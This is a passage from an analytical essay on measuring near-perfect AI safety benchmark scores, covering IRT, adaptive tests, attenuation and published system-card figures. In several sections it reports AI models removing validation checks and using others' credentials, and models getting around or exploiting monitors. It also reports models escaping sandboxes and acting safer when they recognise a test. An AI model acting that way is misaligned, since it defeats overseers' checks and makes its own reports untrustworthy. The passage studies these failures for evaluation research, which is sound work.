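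A better check would estimate each top model's ability twice, from two halves of the items or from two runs, using item parameters fitted to other models. The correlation between the two estimates within the top group would show how repeatable the ranking is. Spagliardi and colleagues compare predicted and observed pass rates for each item and find a typical error of 0.8 points on Anthropic Red Team. But they acknowledge that they used the same data for fitting and checking, and small errors are easy to achieve when most items have similar pass rates.

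### Why discriminations are hard to estimate

Breaking ties between models requires accurate estimates of item discrimination, which are hard to get from a small pool of models that pass nearly everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied this with 192 language models and eight benchmarks covering harmful requests, needless refusals and truthfulness. They removed items that had no valid answers or on which all the models got the same result, leaving 5,067 of 5,255.

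They then divided the models into two halves at random and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second. These are the averages over ten random splits:

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

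Without priors, most of the discrimination that made these items look useful came from which models happened to be in the first half. An item that 99% of models pass has about two failures among 192 models. In about half of all random splits, both failures land in the same half, and the other half contains no evidence about the item's discrimination.

If every model passes an item, the item's estimated difficulty has no lower limit. An item that only one model fails is hardly better, because that single response can decide whether the item looks excellent or useless. If the failing model is also the least safe in the sample, a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 just above that model's ability fits perfectly. A steeper curve always comes slightly closer to this perfect fit, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If the failing model is otherwise one of the safest, the same item appears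 to have little or no discrimination.

Choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination makes the problem worse, because overestimated items are more likely to be chosen. In a simulation in *Estimability before accuracy*, true discriminations had a maximum of about 2, but the largest estimate averaged 5.77 with 40 test-takers and 2.64 with 200. When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the item's information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so mistaking 2 for 5.77 makes the item look about eight times as informative as it is.

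Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, explain that adaptive tests usually treat estimated item parameters as exact, which makes the reported standard errors too small and can bias ability estimates by 0.3 standard deviations or more at the extremes of the scale. In their simulations, a fully Bayesian method that carries the uncertainty about the items into the ability estimates worked best. The effect of calibration error can also be small. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)* found that items with higher discriminations had larger standard errors (correlation 0.82), but penalising the most uncertain items barely changed the ranking of items.

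The priors used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sensibly make extreme values less likely unless the data strongly support them, but we cannot tell from the priors which of two rarely failed items discriminates better. They move uncertain discrimination estimates towards a typical value, and as discriminations become more equal, IRT becomes less able to separate models with the same score.

It is debatable whether these benchmarks support a separate discrimination for each item. The simpler Rasch model gives all items the same discrimination, so AI models with equal pass rates on the same items get equal ability estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject the Rasch model based on likelihood-ratio tests and the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity. But the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complexity more heavily, favours the Rasch model on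 seven of the eight benchmarks. The researchers respond that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold. This is a reasonable argument, but the split-half results show that some of the variation is error.

Testing more models would help. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the error in item parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same models again reduces the noise in their responses but doesn't increase the number of models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models for a test of general knowledge, enough for the data to outweigh the prior, but they came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper calls this harmless for item parameters, which seems optimistic,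 since near-copies add less evidence than unrelated models.

### Adaptive tests and fixed subsets

An adaptive test updates the ability estimate after each response, then chooses the remaining item that is most informative at that ability. A fixed subset uses the same informative items for every model, which makes it easier to share and reuse. The next table shows how many items Spagliardi and colleagues' adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and the results for two other subsets of the same size.

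| Benchmark | Full test | Adaptive items needed | Saving | Fixed subset | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP, biology questions | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | – | 0.82 | 0.97 |

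These are large savings, particularly if people have to grade the replies. But a rank correlation of 0.90 is a modest standard for choosing between the safest models. Among ten models, swapping the first with the fourth and leaving the rest in order gives a correlation of 0.89.

On SafetyBench, the adaptive test reached only 0.82 with 3,000 items. Randomly chosen items reached 0.97, even when the researchers scored them with the same fitted item parameters, so the problem was probably how the adaptive test selected items. The researchers had estimated parameters for more than 11,000 items from just 19 models, and the adaptive test may have repeatedly selected items whose discrimination was overestimated.

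Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found similar savings and a similar limit. They estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (a test of needless refusals) from about ten adaptive items, 97–99% fewer than the full benchmarks use. The error was 18–34% lower than with ten random items. With 25 items, the error was 4–21% lower, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks tested.

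*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also presents three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of the three broad tendencies found in the study. On held-out models, the typical errors were 0.047, 0.041 and 0.065, compared with 0.062, 0.048 and 0.067 for random subsets. A post about the study, with the same title, describes the errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. Tests that precise would rank models almost perfectly, but the rank correlations were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. The errors are more likely to be on a score scale from 0 to 1, which makes them about 4 to 7 percentage points. An error of that size could hide any difference between two models that both score above 95%.

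Neither method can create information that the original items lack. Test information is a sum of terms that are never negative, so a subset can have at most as much as the full test. The following table shows the possibilities for the model at an ability of 2, with a = 1 for every item:

| Items | Information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any 20 of the 100 easy items | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| All 100 easy items | 0.25 | 2.0 |
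| 200 easy items | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 100 easy items and 20 with b = 0 | 2.35 | 0.65 |
| 100 easy items and 20 with b = 2 | 5.25 | 0.44 |

An adaptive test can select the few hard items from a large set of easy ones and save a great deal of money. If all the items are easy, it can only reach the same poor precision as the full test with fewer items, or worse precision if it stops early.

### Harder items and graded scores

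The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends choosing items whose difficulty matches the abilities of interest. For models near the ceiling, this usually means writing new items, which can be useful even if the safest models pass them more than half the time. For example, a model with ability 2 passes an item with difficulty b = 0 about 88% of the time, and 20 such items reduce the standard error of its ability estimate from 2.0 to 0.65.

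Hard items also need to discriminate well between models. If the 20 items with b = 2 had a discrimination of only 0.3, the standard error would be 1.2 instead of 0.44. Ambiguous requests or an unreliable grader could produce such items, because many models would fail them for reasons unrelated to safety. New items also need to measure the same tendency as the old ones. Requests for copyrighted text might spread out the scores of models that all refuse to help with weapons, but they wouldn't show which is better at refusing requests about weapons. The evaluator must also try the items on current models, because parameters fitted to older ones may no longer apply.

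Graded scoring gets more information from the existing items. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that their pass/fail scoring discards information about severity. Keeping the full scale would distinguish a model whose one failure was a careless sentence from a model that gave complete instructions, but it wouldn't separate two models that got the highest rating for every reply.

Probabilities could separate models that score at the maximum. Two models might both refuse every request in a single run, even if one has a 99.99% chance of refusing each request and the other a 98% chance. Takayama and Shimizu developed a way to combine such probabilities with pass/fail results. In their simulations, which started with pass/fail results from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 more models improved the estimates of the item parameters slightly more than adding pass/fail results from 100 more.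 They assumed that the probabilities have the same average as the pass/fail results and are less noisy.

That second assumption failed on real data from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. For 22 models with both kinds of data, ability estimates tended to be higher when based on pass/fail results. A model that assigns a 60% probability to the right answer scores 0.6 on the probability scale but usually gets a full pass on the pass/fail scale. An evaluator who mixed the two could therefore make a model look better or worse only because of how its responses were recorded. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models, and a free-text refusal has no single answer whose probability could be looked up. For those models, the evaluator would have to estimate the chance of refusal from many replies to each request.

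## What a near-perfect score is evidence of

Suppose an evaluator correlates models' pass rates on a refusal test with the share of human attacks each model withstood. If nearly every model passes nearly every item, this correlation, called the validity coefficient, can be low even when the test measures the right thing.

### How noise hides a real relationship

Random errors in two measures lower the correlation between them, which psychometricians call attenuation. If the errors in one measure are unrelated to the errors in the other,

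observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the attack results have a reliability of 0.8. If a ceiling reduces the refusal test's reliability to 0.3, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or 0.39. If the test's reliability were 0.9, the observed correlation would be about 0.68. An evaluator who sees 0.39 could easily conclude that the test is a poor guide to resistance, when the correlation is low because the scores hardly differ.

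In 1904 Spearman proposed reversing the calculation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This recovers 0.8 here, but only because we know both reliabilities. Near the ceiling, an estimate of 0.15 or 0.6 for the refusal test's reliability would be unsurprising. An estimate of 0.15 would give a corrected correlation of 1.13, which is impossible, and 0.6 would give 0.57. Alpha tends to underestimate reliability, so using it usually makes the corrected value too high.

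The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 20 models, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.39 runs from −0.06 to 0.71. Dividing both ends by 0.49 gives −0.13 to 1.45.

A more serious problem arises when the errors in the two tests are related, for example because the same grader scored both and is more lenient towards some models. If the true correlation were zero and the shared grader produced an observed correlation of 0.3, the correction would raise the observed figure to 0.61.

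### Correcting for a narrow pool

A narrow pool of models lowers a correlation even if every score is exact. Let r be the correlation in the narrow pool, and let u be the SD of pass rates in a wider pool divided by the SD in the narrow one. The standard correction for range restriction estimates the correlation in the wider pool as

ru ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

On SimpleSafetyTests, the SD of pass rates was 24 points for all 15 models and 4.3 for the seven strongest, so u, the ratio of the two, is about 5.6. If pass rates correlated at 0.3 with resistance to attack among those seven, the formula would give a correlation of 0.87 for all 15. But a correlation of 0.3 from seven models has a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.86, which the formula converts to −0.97 to 0.99.

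The formula assumes that a straight line relates the two measures and that the scatter around the line is the same at every pass rate. Both assumptions are doubtful near the maximum. The step from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as large in log-odds as the step from 50% to 51%. If resistance to attack follows the log-odds, a line fitted to weak models will be far too flat for strong ones.

Even when the assumptions hold, the correction adjusts only for a narrow selection of models, not for a ceiling on scores. The corrected correlation may also be the wrong one to use, because a developer choosing between strong models needs to know how well the test works among them, which the uncorrected correlation describes.

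### How unequal pass rates create false factors

Unequal pass rates limit how strongly two items can correlate. If 98% of models pass one item and 80% pass another, at most 2% can fail both. If the items were unrelated, 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4%, would fail both. The difference, 0.016, is the largest possible covariance. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.14 and 0.40, gives a maximum correlation of 0.29.

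This limit can mislead factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that correlate highly with each other and attributes each group to an underlying tendency, or factor. Imagine four items that depend perfectly on a single tendency, so that a model that fails one item also fails every harder one. Their correlations are:

| Pass rate | 98% | 97% | 80% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
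| 97% | 0.81 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 1 |

The two easy items form one group and the two harder items form another. Many analysts keep every factor whose eigenvalue, a measure of how much variance it accounts for, is above 1. The second eigenvalue here is 1.24, so these analysts would report two factors and might name them "blunt requests" and "subtle requests", although only one tendency exists. IRT is less prone to this mistake because it estimates a separate difficulty for each item.

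### Do safety benchmarks agree with each other?

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. The researchers grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims under labels such as "reasoning" or "refusal", then calculated Spearman's correlation between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks.

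The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. For benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

A ceiling effect could have contributed to this gap. The study excluded four of the 56 benchmarks as saturated because the best model's score exceeded the median model's by less than 5% of the score range. It didn't report a reliability coefficient for each remaining benchmark or correct the correlations for attenuation, so it didn't test how much of the gap came from noisy rankings.

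A rough calculation suggests that measurement error near the maximum score explains little of the gap between the safety and capability correlations. Suppose capability benchmarks correlate at 0.70 with no measurement error, and safety benchmarks have the same true correlation but an observed correlation of 0.41. The safety benchmarks would then need an average reliability of 0.59. Under the earlier approximation for equally difficult items, with σ² = 1, a reliability of 0.59 corresponds to about 1.4 failures per model. Even on a test of only 100 items, the typical model would then score 98.6%, and the study would have excluded the benchmark because no model could score five points higher.

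The screen is less dependable for short tests. If 53 identical models each had a 95% chance of passing each of 100 items, there would be a 27% chance that at least one got a perfect score. The best model would then be about five points above the median, and the benchmark could stay in the study even though its true reliability was zero. However, the study used up to 1,000 items per benchmark, and a five-point gap would almost never arise by chance on a test that long.

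The gap was larger among models released from October 2024 onwards (0.38) than among older ones (0.21). Stronger ceiling effects on safety tests would produce this pattern, but so would developers making different choices about what their models should refuse. Using the study's data to calculate reliability separately for each generation could help decide between these explanations.

An item-level analysis also points to real differences between benchmarks. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses to each pair of benchmarks and predicted them using either one shared ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label and by 0.012 for capability benchmarks.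 A ceiling alone is unlikely to explain this, since splitting uninformative data usually makes predictions worse. But the IRT model gave every item the same discrimination, so some of the improvement could come from differences in how well the benchmarks discriminate between models.

The labels probably explain part of the gap. "Unsafe behaviour", for instance, covers both WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. There is little reason to expect the two tests to rank models alike. The researchers also say that weak agreement may reflect concepts with several dimensions rather than badly built tests.

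Strong agreement between benchmarks isn't proof of validity either. Capability benchmarks with different labels agreed as well as those with the same label, probably because larger and newer models do better on nearly all of them. In a regression across pairs of benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-text replies. Two saturated tests could therefore agree because they share a scoring format.

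### Three factors, or three kinds of grader?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to estimate how many tendencies underlie scores on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with item response theory (IRT), then analysed how these abilities correlated across the 134 models with complete data. Analysing abilities instead of single items avoids most of the problems caused by unequal pass rates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two factors 69% and three factors 77%.

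| Factor | Benchmarks | How the replies were graded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

The clearest result is that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and model abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are −0.67 and −0.77. Attenuation can't explain these negative correlations, because random error moves correlations towards zero and doesn't reverse their sign. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found the same trade-off with a different pool,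 with an average correlation of −0.42 under one language-model grader and −0.48 when another regraded four of the benchmarks.

A near-perfect refusal score is more informative next to a score for answering harmless requests. Averaging the two scores would hide the trade-off, because a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything would both average 50%.

The number of factors is less certain. The usual fit criteria gave conflicting results, and one version of the analysis kept only two factors. When the researchers fitted IRT models directly to all the items, one criterion favoured two dimensions, but predictions for held-out models kept improving slightly up to four. Their conclusion that the robust finding is at least two tendencies seems right.

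The names of the factors are also questionable. The table shows that the three groups of benchmarks match three kinds of grader. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, yet it falls in the same group as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. AdvBench contains blunt harmful requests, so "contextual harm" is an odd name for a factor based on it. The study used each benchmark's prescribed grader, so it can't separate the effect of the grader from that of the content. Regrading all the replies with one language model would show whether the same groups still appear.

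Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their results conservative because measurement error weakens the correlations between abilities. This is true of their claim that some benchmarks measure the same thing, but not of any claim that two benchmarks measure different things, because error makes any two benchmarks look more different than they are.

### Does HarmBench measure one tendency?

Stewart and colleagues asked the same question about a single benchmark, HarmBench, which they chose because the other refusal datasets in HELM Safety were saturated. They first compared the eigenvalues of HarmBench's item correlations with those of random data with the same pass rates, and several of HarmBench's exceeded the random cut-off. This is weak evidence against a single tendency, since the four-item example above also has a second large eigenvalue. The researchers use this check only as a screen and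 rely mainly on comparing IRT models.

Using separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests lowered the IRT model's best log-loss from 0.322 to 0.258, which means the typical probability it assigned to the actual outcome rose from 72% to 77%. The improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data. A version with seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's areas of harm, did only slightly better, at 0.255.

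The two-parameter model with one ability may not have been fitted properly. Its log-loss was 0.470, much worse than the simpler Rasch model's 0.330, and it also fitted the training data worse. The worse training fit shouldn't happen if the software finds the best fit, because Rasch is a special case of the two-parameter model. The conclusion doesn't depend on the 0.470 figure, because among Rasch models, going from one ability to three lowered the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

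Much of the improvement comes from the copyright items. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79 with each other, but only at 0.45 and 0.60 with ability on copyright requests. When the researchers removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. A single score may therefore lose less information for requests that could cause physical harm than it does for the full set of items.

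The second test compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models item by item. Matching the models on a single overall ability left 13 of the 398 items with suspicious differences, and matching on ability with the same type of request left only one. If HarmBench measured a single tendency equally well for every developer, matching on overall ability should have left almost none.

The fall from 13 flagged items to 1 can exaggerate how much the developer differences shrank, because it depends on a very strict threshold. The researchers set it so that even one flagged item would be unlikely if there were no real developer effect. With an ordinary 5% threshold for each item, the count fell from 94 to 50, and chance alone would flag about 20. By that measure, matching on the type of request removed only about 60% of the excess over chance. The researchers also warn that the narrower ability estimates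 can absorb genuine differences between developers, because those estimates come from the same items being tested.

Both results depend on 81 related models and two language-model graders, and other graders might have produced a different response matrix. Neither test can work on a dataset that nearly every model passes. Nobody knows whether a saturated refusal score reflects one tendency or several, because finding out would require data with more failures.

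### Evidence that does not need differences between models

A perfect score is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model is less likely to get one. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model has a 90% chance of a perfect score. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance, a perfect score raises the probability that the model is safe to 95%. If an unsafe model has a 60% chance, a perfect score raises it only to 60%. This calculation doesn't depend on how much other models' scores differ, so it still works when most models score near the maximum.

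The evaluator can start by listing the ways a model could do harm and checking which of them the test items cover. Psychometricians call this coverage content validity. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A model could therefore get perfect scores on all of these questions without having been tested for any of those three capabilities.

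The form of the items matters as well as their topics. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a request at first and then comply after the user has reframed it several times, a failure that single-prompt items can't detect, however many there are.

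A model already known to be unsafe, such as Dolly v2 on SimpleSafetyTests, can serve as a positive control. The best controls have the weakness the evaluator is worried about. Dolly v2 shows only that a test can detect direct compliance with harmful requests. To show that the test can detect a hidden weakness, the evaluator needs a control that behaves well except under particular conditions.

If the test catches all ten controls, that is encouraging, but the 95% upper bound on the share of similar models it would miss is still 26%. The result also applies only to weaknesses like those of the controls.

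Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built controls for a different problem, in which models behave more cautiously in a test than they normally would. Their system prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should be as careful as possible. Some models became cautious on every HarmBench item, others only in their weakest area of harm, and others only when a trigger phrase appeared. A person-fit statistic, which flags unlikely combinations of passes and failures, caught 90% of the models that were cautious only in their weakest area and 97% of those that responded to a trigger phrase, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It caught only 35% of the models that were cautious on every item.

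Person-fit statistics are weak near the maximum score because they look for patterns such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, and a perfect score contains no failures. Passing every item is also the most likely pattern for a model with high enough ability. To catch models that were cautious on every item, the researchers compared each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model. This worked 84% of the time, but it requires an honest earlier result, which an evaluator testing a new model won't have.

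Evaluators should also run the test on a system that does nothing. Caban cites a study in which agents that took no action passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking benchmark. On many safety tests such an agent would score 100%, since it never does harm. If its score matches that of the model under evaluation, evaluators should also measure whether the model does its job.

**Harder variants.** The evaluator can also test a single model on different versions of the same request. One version might ask directly, another might place the request in a story, and a third might spread it over ten messages. If the model fails more often as the request becomes harder to recognise, the test is detecting a real difference. Passing every version is stronger evidence of safety if a positive control fails the same versions.

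**Failures in use.** A test result also implies a prediction about deployment. If a model had no failures in 1,000 test responses, its failure rate on comparable requests should be below about 0.3%. Finding 12 failures in a random sample of 1,000 such requests from real users would show that the test conditions were misleading. Finding no failures would be weaker evidence that the test conditions were sound, because monitoring can miss failures and real users may not have tried the most dangerous requests.

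OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen made this kind of comparison in November 2026, as described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared results from a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. The matching was approximate and the pool was small, but a gap of at least 10 points in every model is hard to dismiss.

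OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures. These audits found models that used other people's credentials and models that removed validation checks blocking their progress. Such findings prove that a failure is possible, but РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) points out that they don't show how common it is in real use, because the results depend on the auditors' access and resources. An audit can therefore refute a claim that a model never does something, but it can't replace an estimated failure rate.

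### Did the model recognise the test?

A model might pass every item because it has recognised the test and behaves differently when it thinks someone is checking. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It is a serious rival explanation of a perfect score because a model that behaves safely only when tested would give the same responses as a model that is actually safe. Adding more items of the same kind, using a better grader or repeating the run would not rule it out.

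Models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of transcripts from automated behavioural audits, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%.

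Cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of which way the choices changed, or by how much. This is a good objection because awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. In the OpenAI study, the models' reasoning included statements that they were being tested in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of cases from real use, yet they did worse in the test cases. The purpose their reasoning gave for the test seems to have mattered most. They succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly described the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when it described the test as being about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warnings as an attack.

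*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 37 open-weight models, describes test results as an optimistic upper bound on safety in deployment, but some of its findings don't fit that description. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when requests had a hypothetical framing, and on some HarmBench comparisons compliance rose by up to 30 points. A hypothetical framing suggests that nothing real is at stake. If test conditions suggest the same, a model could look less safe in a test than it is in use. But hypothetical framing is also an old way to get around refusals, so the effect may have little to do with recognising a test.

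The findings of both studies make a single rate of evaluation awareness hard to interpret. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that evaluators should report what kind of test a model thinks it is taking, because different beliefs affect its behaviour differently. A model may become more cautious if it suspects a safety test, but may try harder to comply if it suspects a capability test.

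An evaluator could compare the failure rates of responses with and without signs that the model knew it was being tested, but this is weak evidence when scores are near the maximum. Suppose a model fails 2 of 1,000 requests and shows signs of awareness on 400 of them. Even if awareness had no effect on failures, both would fall among the other 600 requests 36% of the time. The two groups of requests may also differ, since blunt requests are probably easier both to recognise as tests and to refuse.

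A randomised experiment is better. The evaluator sends each request in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one made as realistic as possible, and compares the results. The requests need to be hard enough to produce failures, because the exact paired test needs at least six requests whose results differ between the two versions, and a saturated set may never produce six. Realism is also hard to achieve. OpenAI found that models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations when the simulated tools respond inconsistently, and that each generation of models is better at noticing.

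If no such experiment is possible, the evaluator can exclude the doubtful responses and recalculate the bound. Suppose a model passes 1,000 requests but shows signs of recognising the test in 430 of them. Using only the other 570 raises the upper bound on the failure rate slightly, from 0.3% to about 0.5%. But if the model recognised the most dangerous requests most often, the remaining 570 would be mostly mild, and passing them would be poor evidence about how it handles the more dangerous ones.

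## How near-ceiling results are reported, and a worked report

Most near-perfect safety scores are published in system cards, where developers describe how they tested a model. Recent cards are fairly open about ceilings. Developers retire tests that nearly every new model passes, and some warn against reading too much into zero failures. But a percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain it is, and readers often need more than the headline figures to work that out.

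### System cards and an outside evaluation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company dropped two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that uses planted instructions to hijack a model, because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI had already introduced harder "Production Benchmarks" when its standard tests of harmful requests became relatively saturated. These use difficult conversations from real traffic, chosen because existing models were not yet responding well. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Half of these prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes a high score more convincing.

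A test can also stop being useful when scores are well below 100%. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, a test of health advice, is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models, although the five models in the card scored only 55.8 to 58.3 out of 100. The same models scored 51.8 to 64.7 on the newer HealthBench Professional. OpenAI recommends the newer test because gains on it have predicted gains on other tests much better.

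Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 likewise announced "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of the model's safeguards. The executive summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's rate of harmless responses to single requests as "slightly lower" than its predecessor's. Near the maximum, a slightly lower pass rate can mean many more failures. According to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6, so its failure rate was nearly three times as high. Anthropic had also added a category for illegal and controlled substances, which could explain part of the increase if the older score didn't include it.

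According to Business Standard, Google DeepMind also combines automated tests with human attackers and reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities. The newspaper notes that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer's own tests missed. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several configurations of a later OpenAI model before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One test consisted of requests for help with evading biological screening. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

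The early variant's failures are evidence that the test can detect a model with weak safeguards. The updated model's perfect score is harder to interpret. It would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 6% if the test had 50 requests and 1% if it had 300. If OpenAI tuned the update on the same requests or close variants, the score would be weak evidence about other requests, and SecureBio would need to test the model on new ones.

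### What readers can calculate from published results

OpenAI reports that its models' success rate against indirect prompt injection, in which third-party content contains malicious instructions, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Calculating a confidence interval for the 0.21% requires the number of failures, which can't be determined from the percentage alone. One failure in 476 queries and 21 in 10,000 both round to 0.21%, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.01% to 1.2% for the first and 0.13% to 0.32% for the second.

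A rounded score can imply a minimum sample size. OpenAI reports 99.99% on a related test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions. If this is a simple proportion, the model failed at least once, so the test had at least 6,667 queries, because one failure in fewer queries would round to 0.02% or more. The queries may not be independent, though, because an automated attacker can send many versions of one idea.

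The same method works when a model has zero failures, if another model's result is available. OpenAI tested whether models would try to get around a second model that had blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and exploited a misconfigured monitor in 0.3%, while Astra never tried. A rate reported as 0.3% requires at least 286 runs. If Astra had as many, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, still well below Sol's 5%. OpenAI rightly adds that finding no failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

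Anthropic's sandbox test allows better calculations because its approximate size is public. The company gave models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside. The counts and intervals below assume exactly 1,800 scenarios:

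| Model | Failure rate | Approximate failures | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | 2.6% to 4.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | 4.2% to 6.2% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 378 | 19.2% to 22.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | 36.8% to 41.3% |

The top two models differ by about four scenarios, too few to rank them. Sonnet 5.5 is probably worse than both, and the two older models certainly are. KR-21 for all five is above 0.99, mostly because of the older models. For the three newest alone, it is still 0.83, because each failed more than 50 times and Sonnet 5.5 failed more often than the other two. A paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires each model's result on each scenario. If many scenarios exploit the same weakness, the intervals are too narrow.

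Published rates also depend on how many attempts count as one result. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 prompt-injection attacks. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 0.21% failure rate per query is equivalent to a 3.1% chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed. The two tests used different attacks and safeguards, which could account for the remaining gap between 3.1% and 8.5%.

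*Application*, a chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, warns that many published comparisons of attack success rates ignore this difference. In one experiment it cites, researchers sent harmful prompts with no jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a very high temperature. They counted a prompt as successful if any of its 50 replies was harmful, and the success rate was 83%, as high as some sophisticated jailbreaks achieve. The chapter recommends stating the counting rule beside every rate.

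### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

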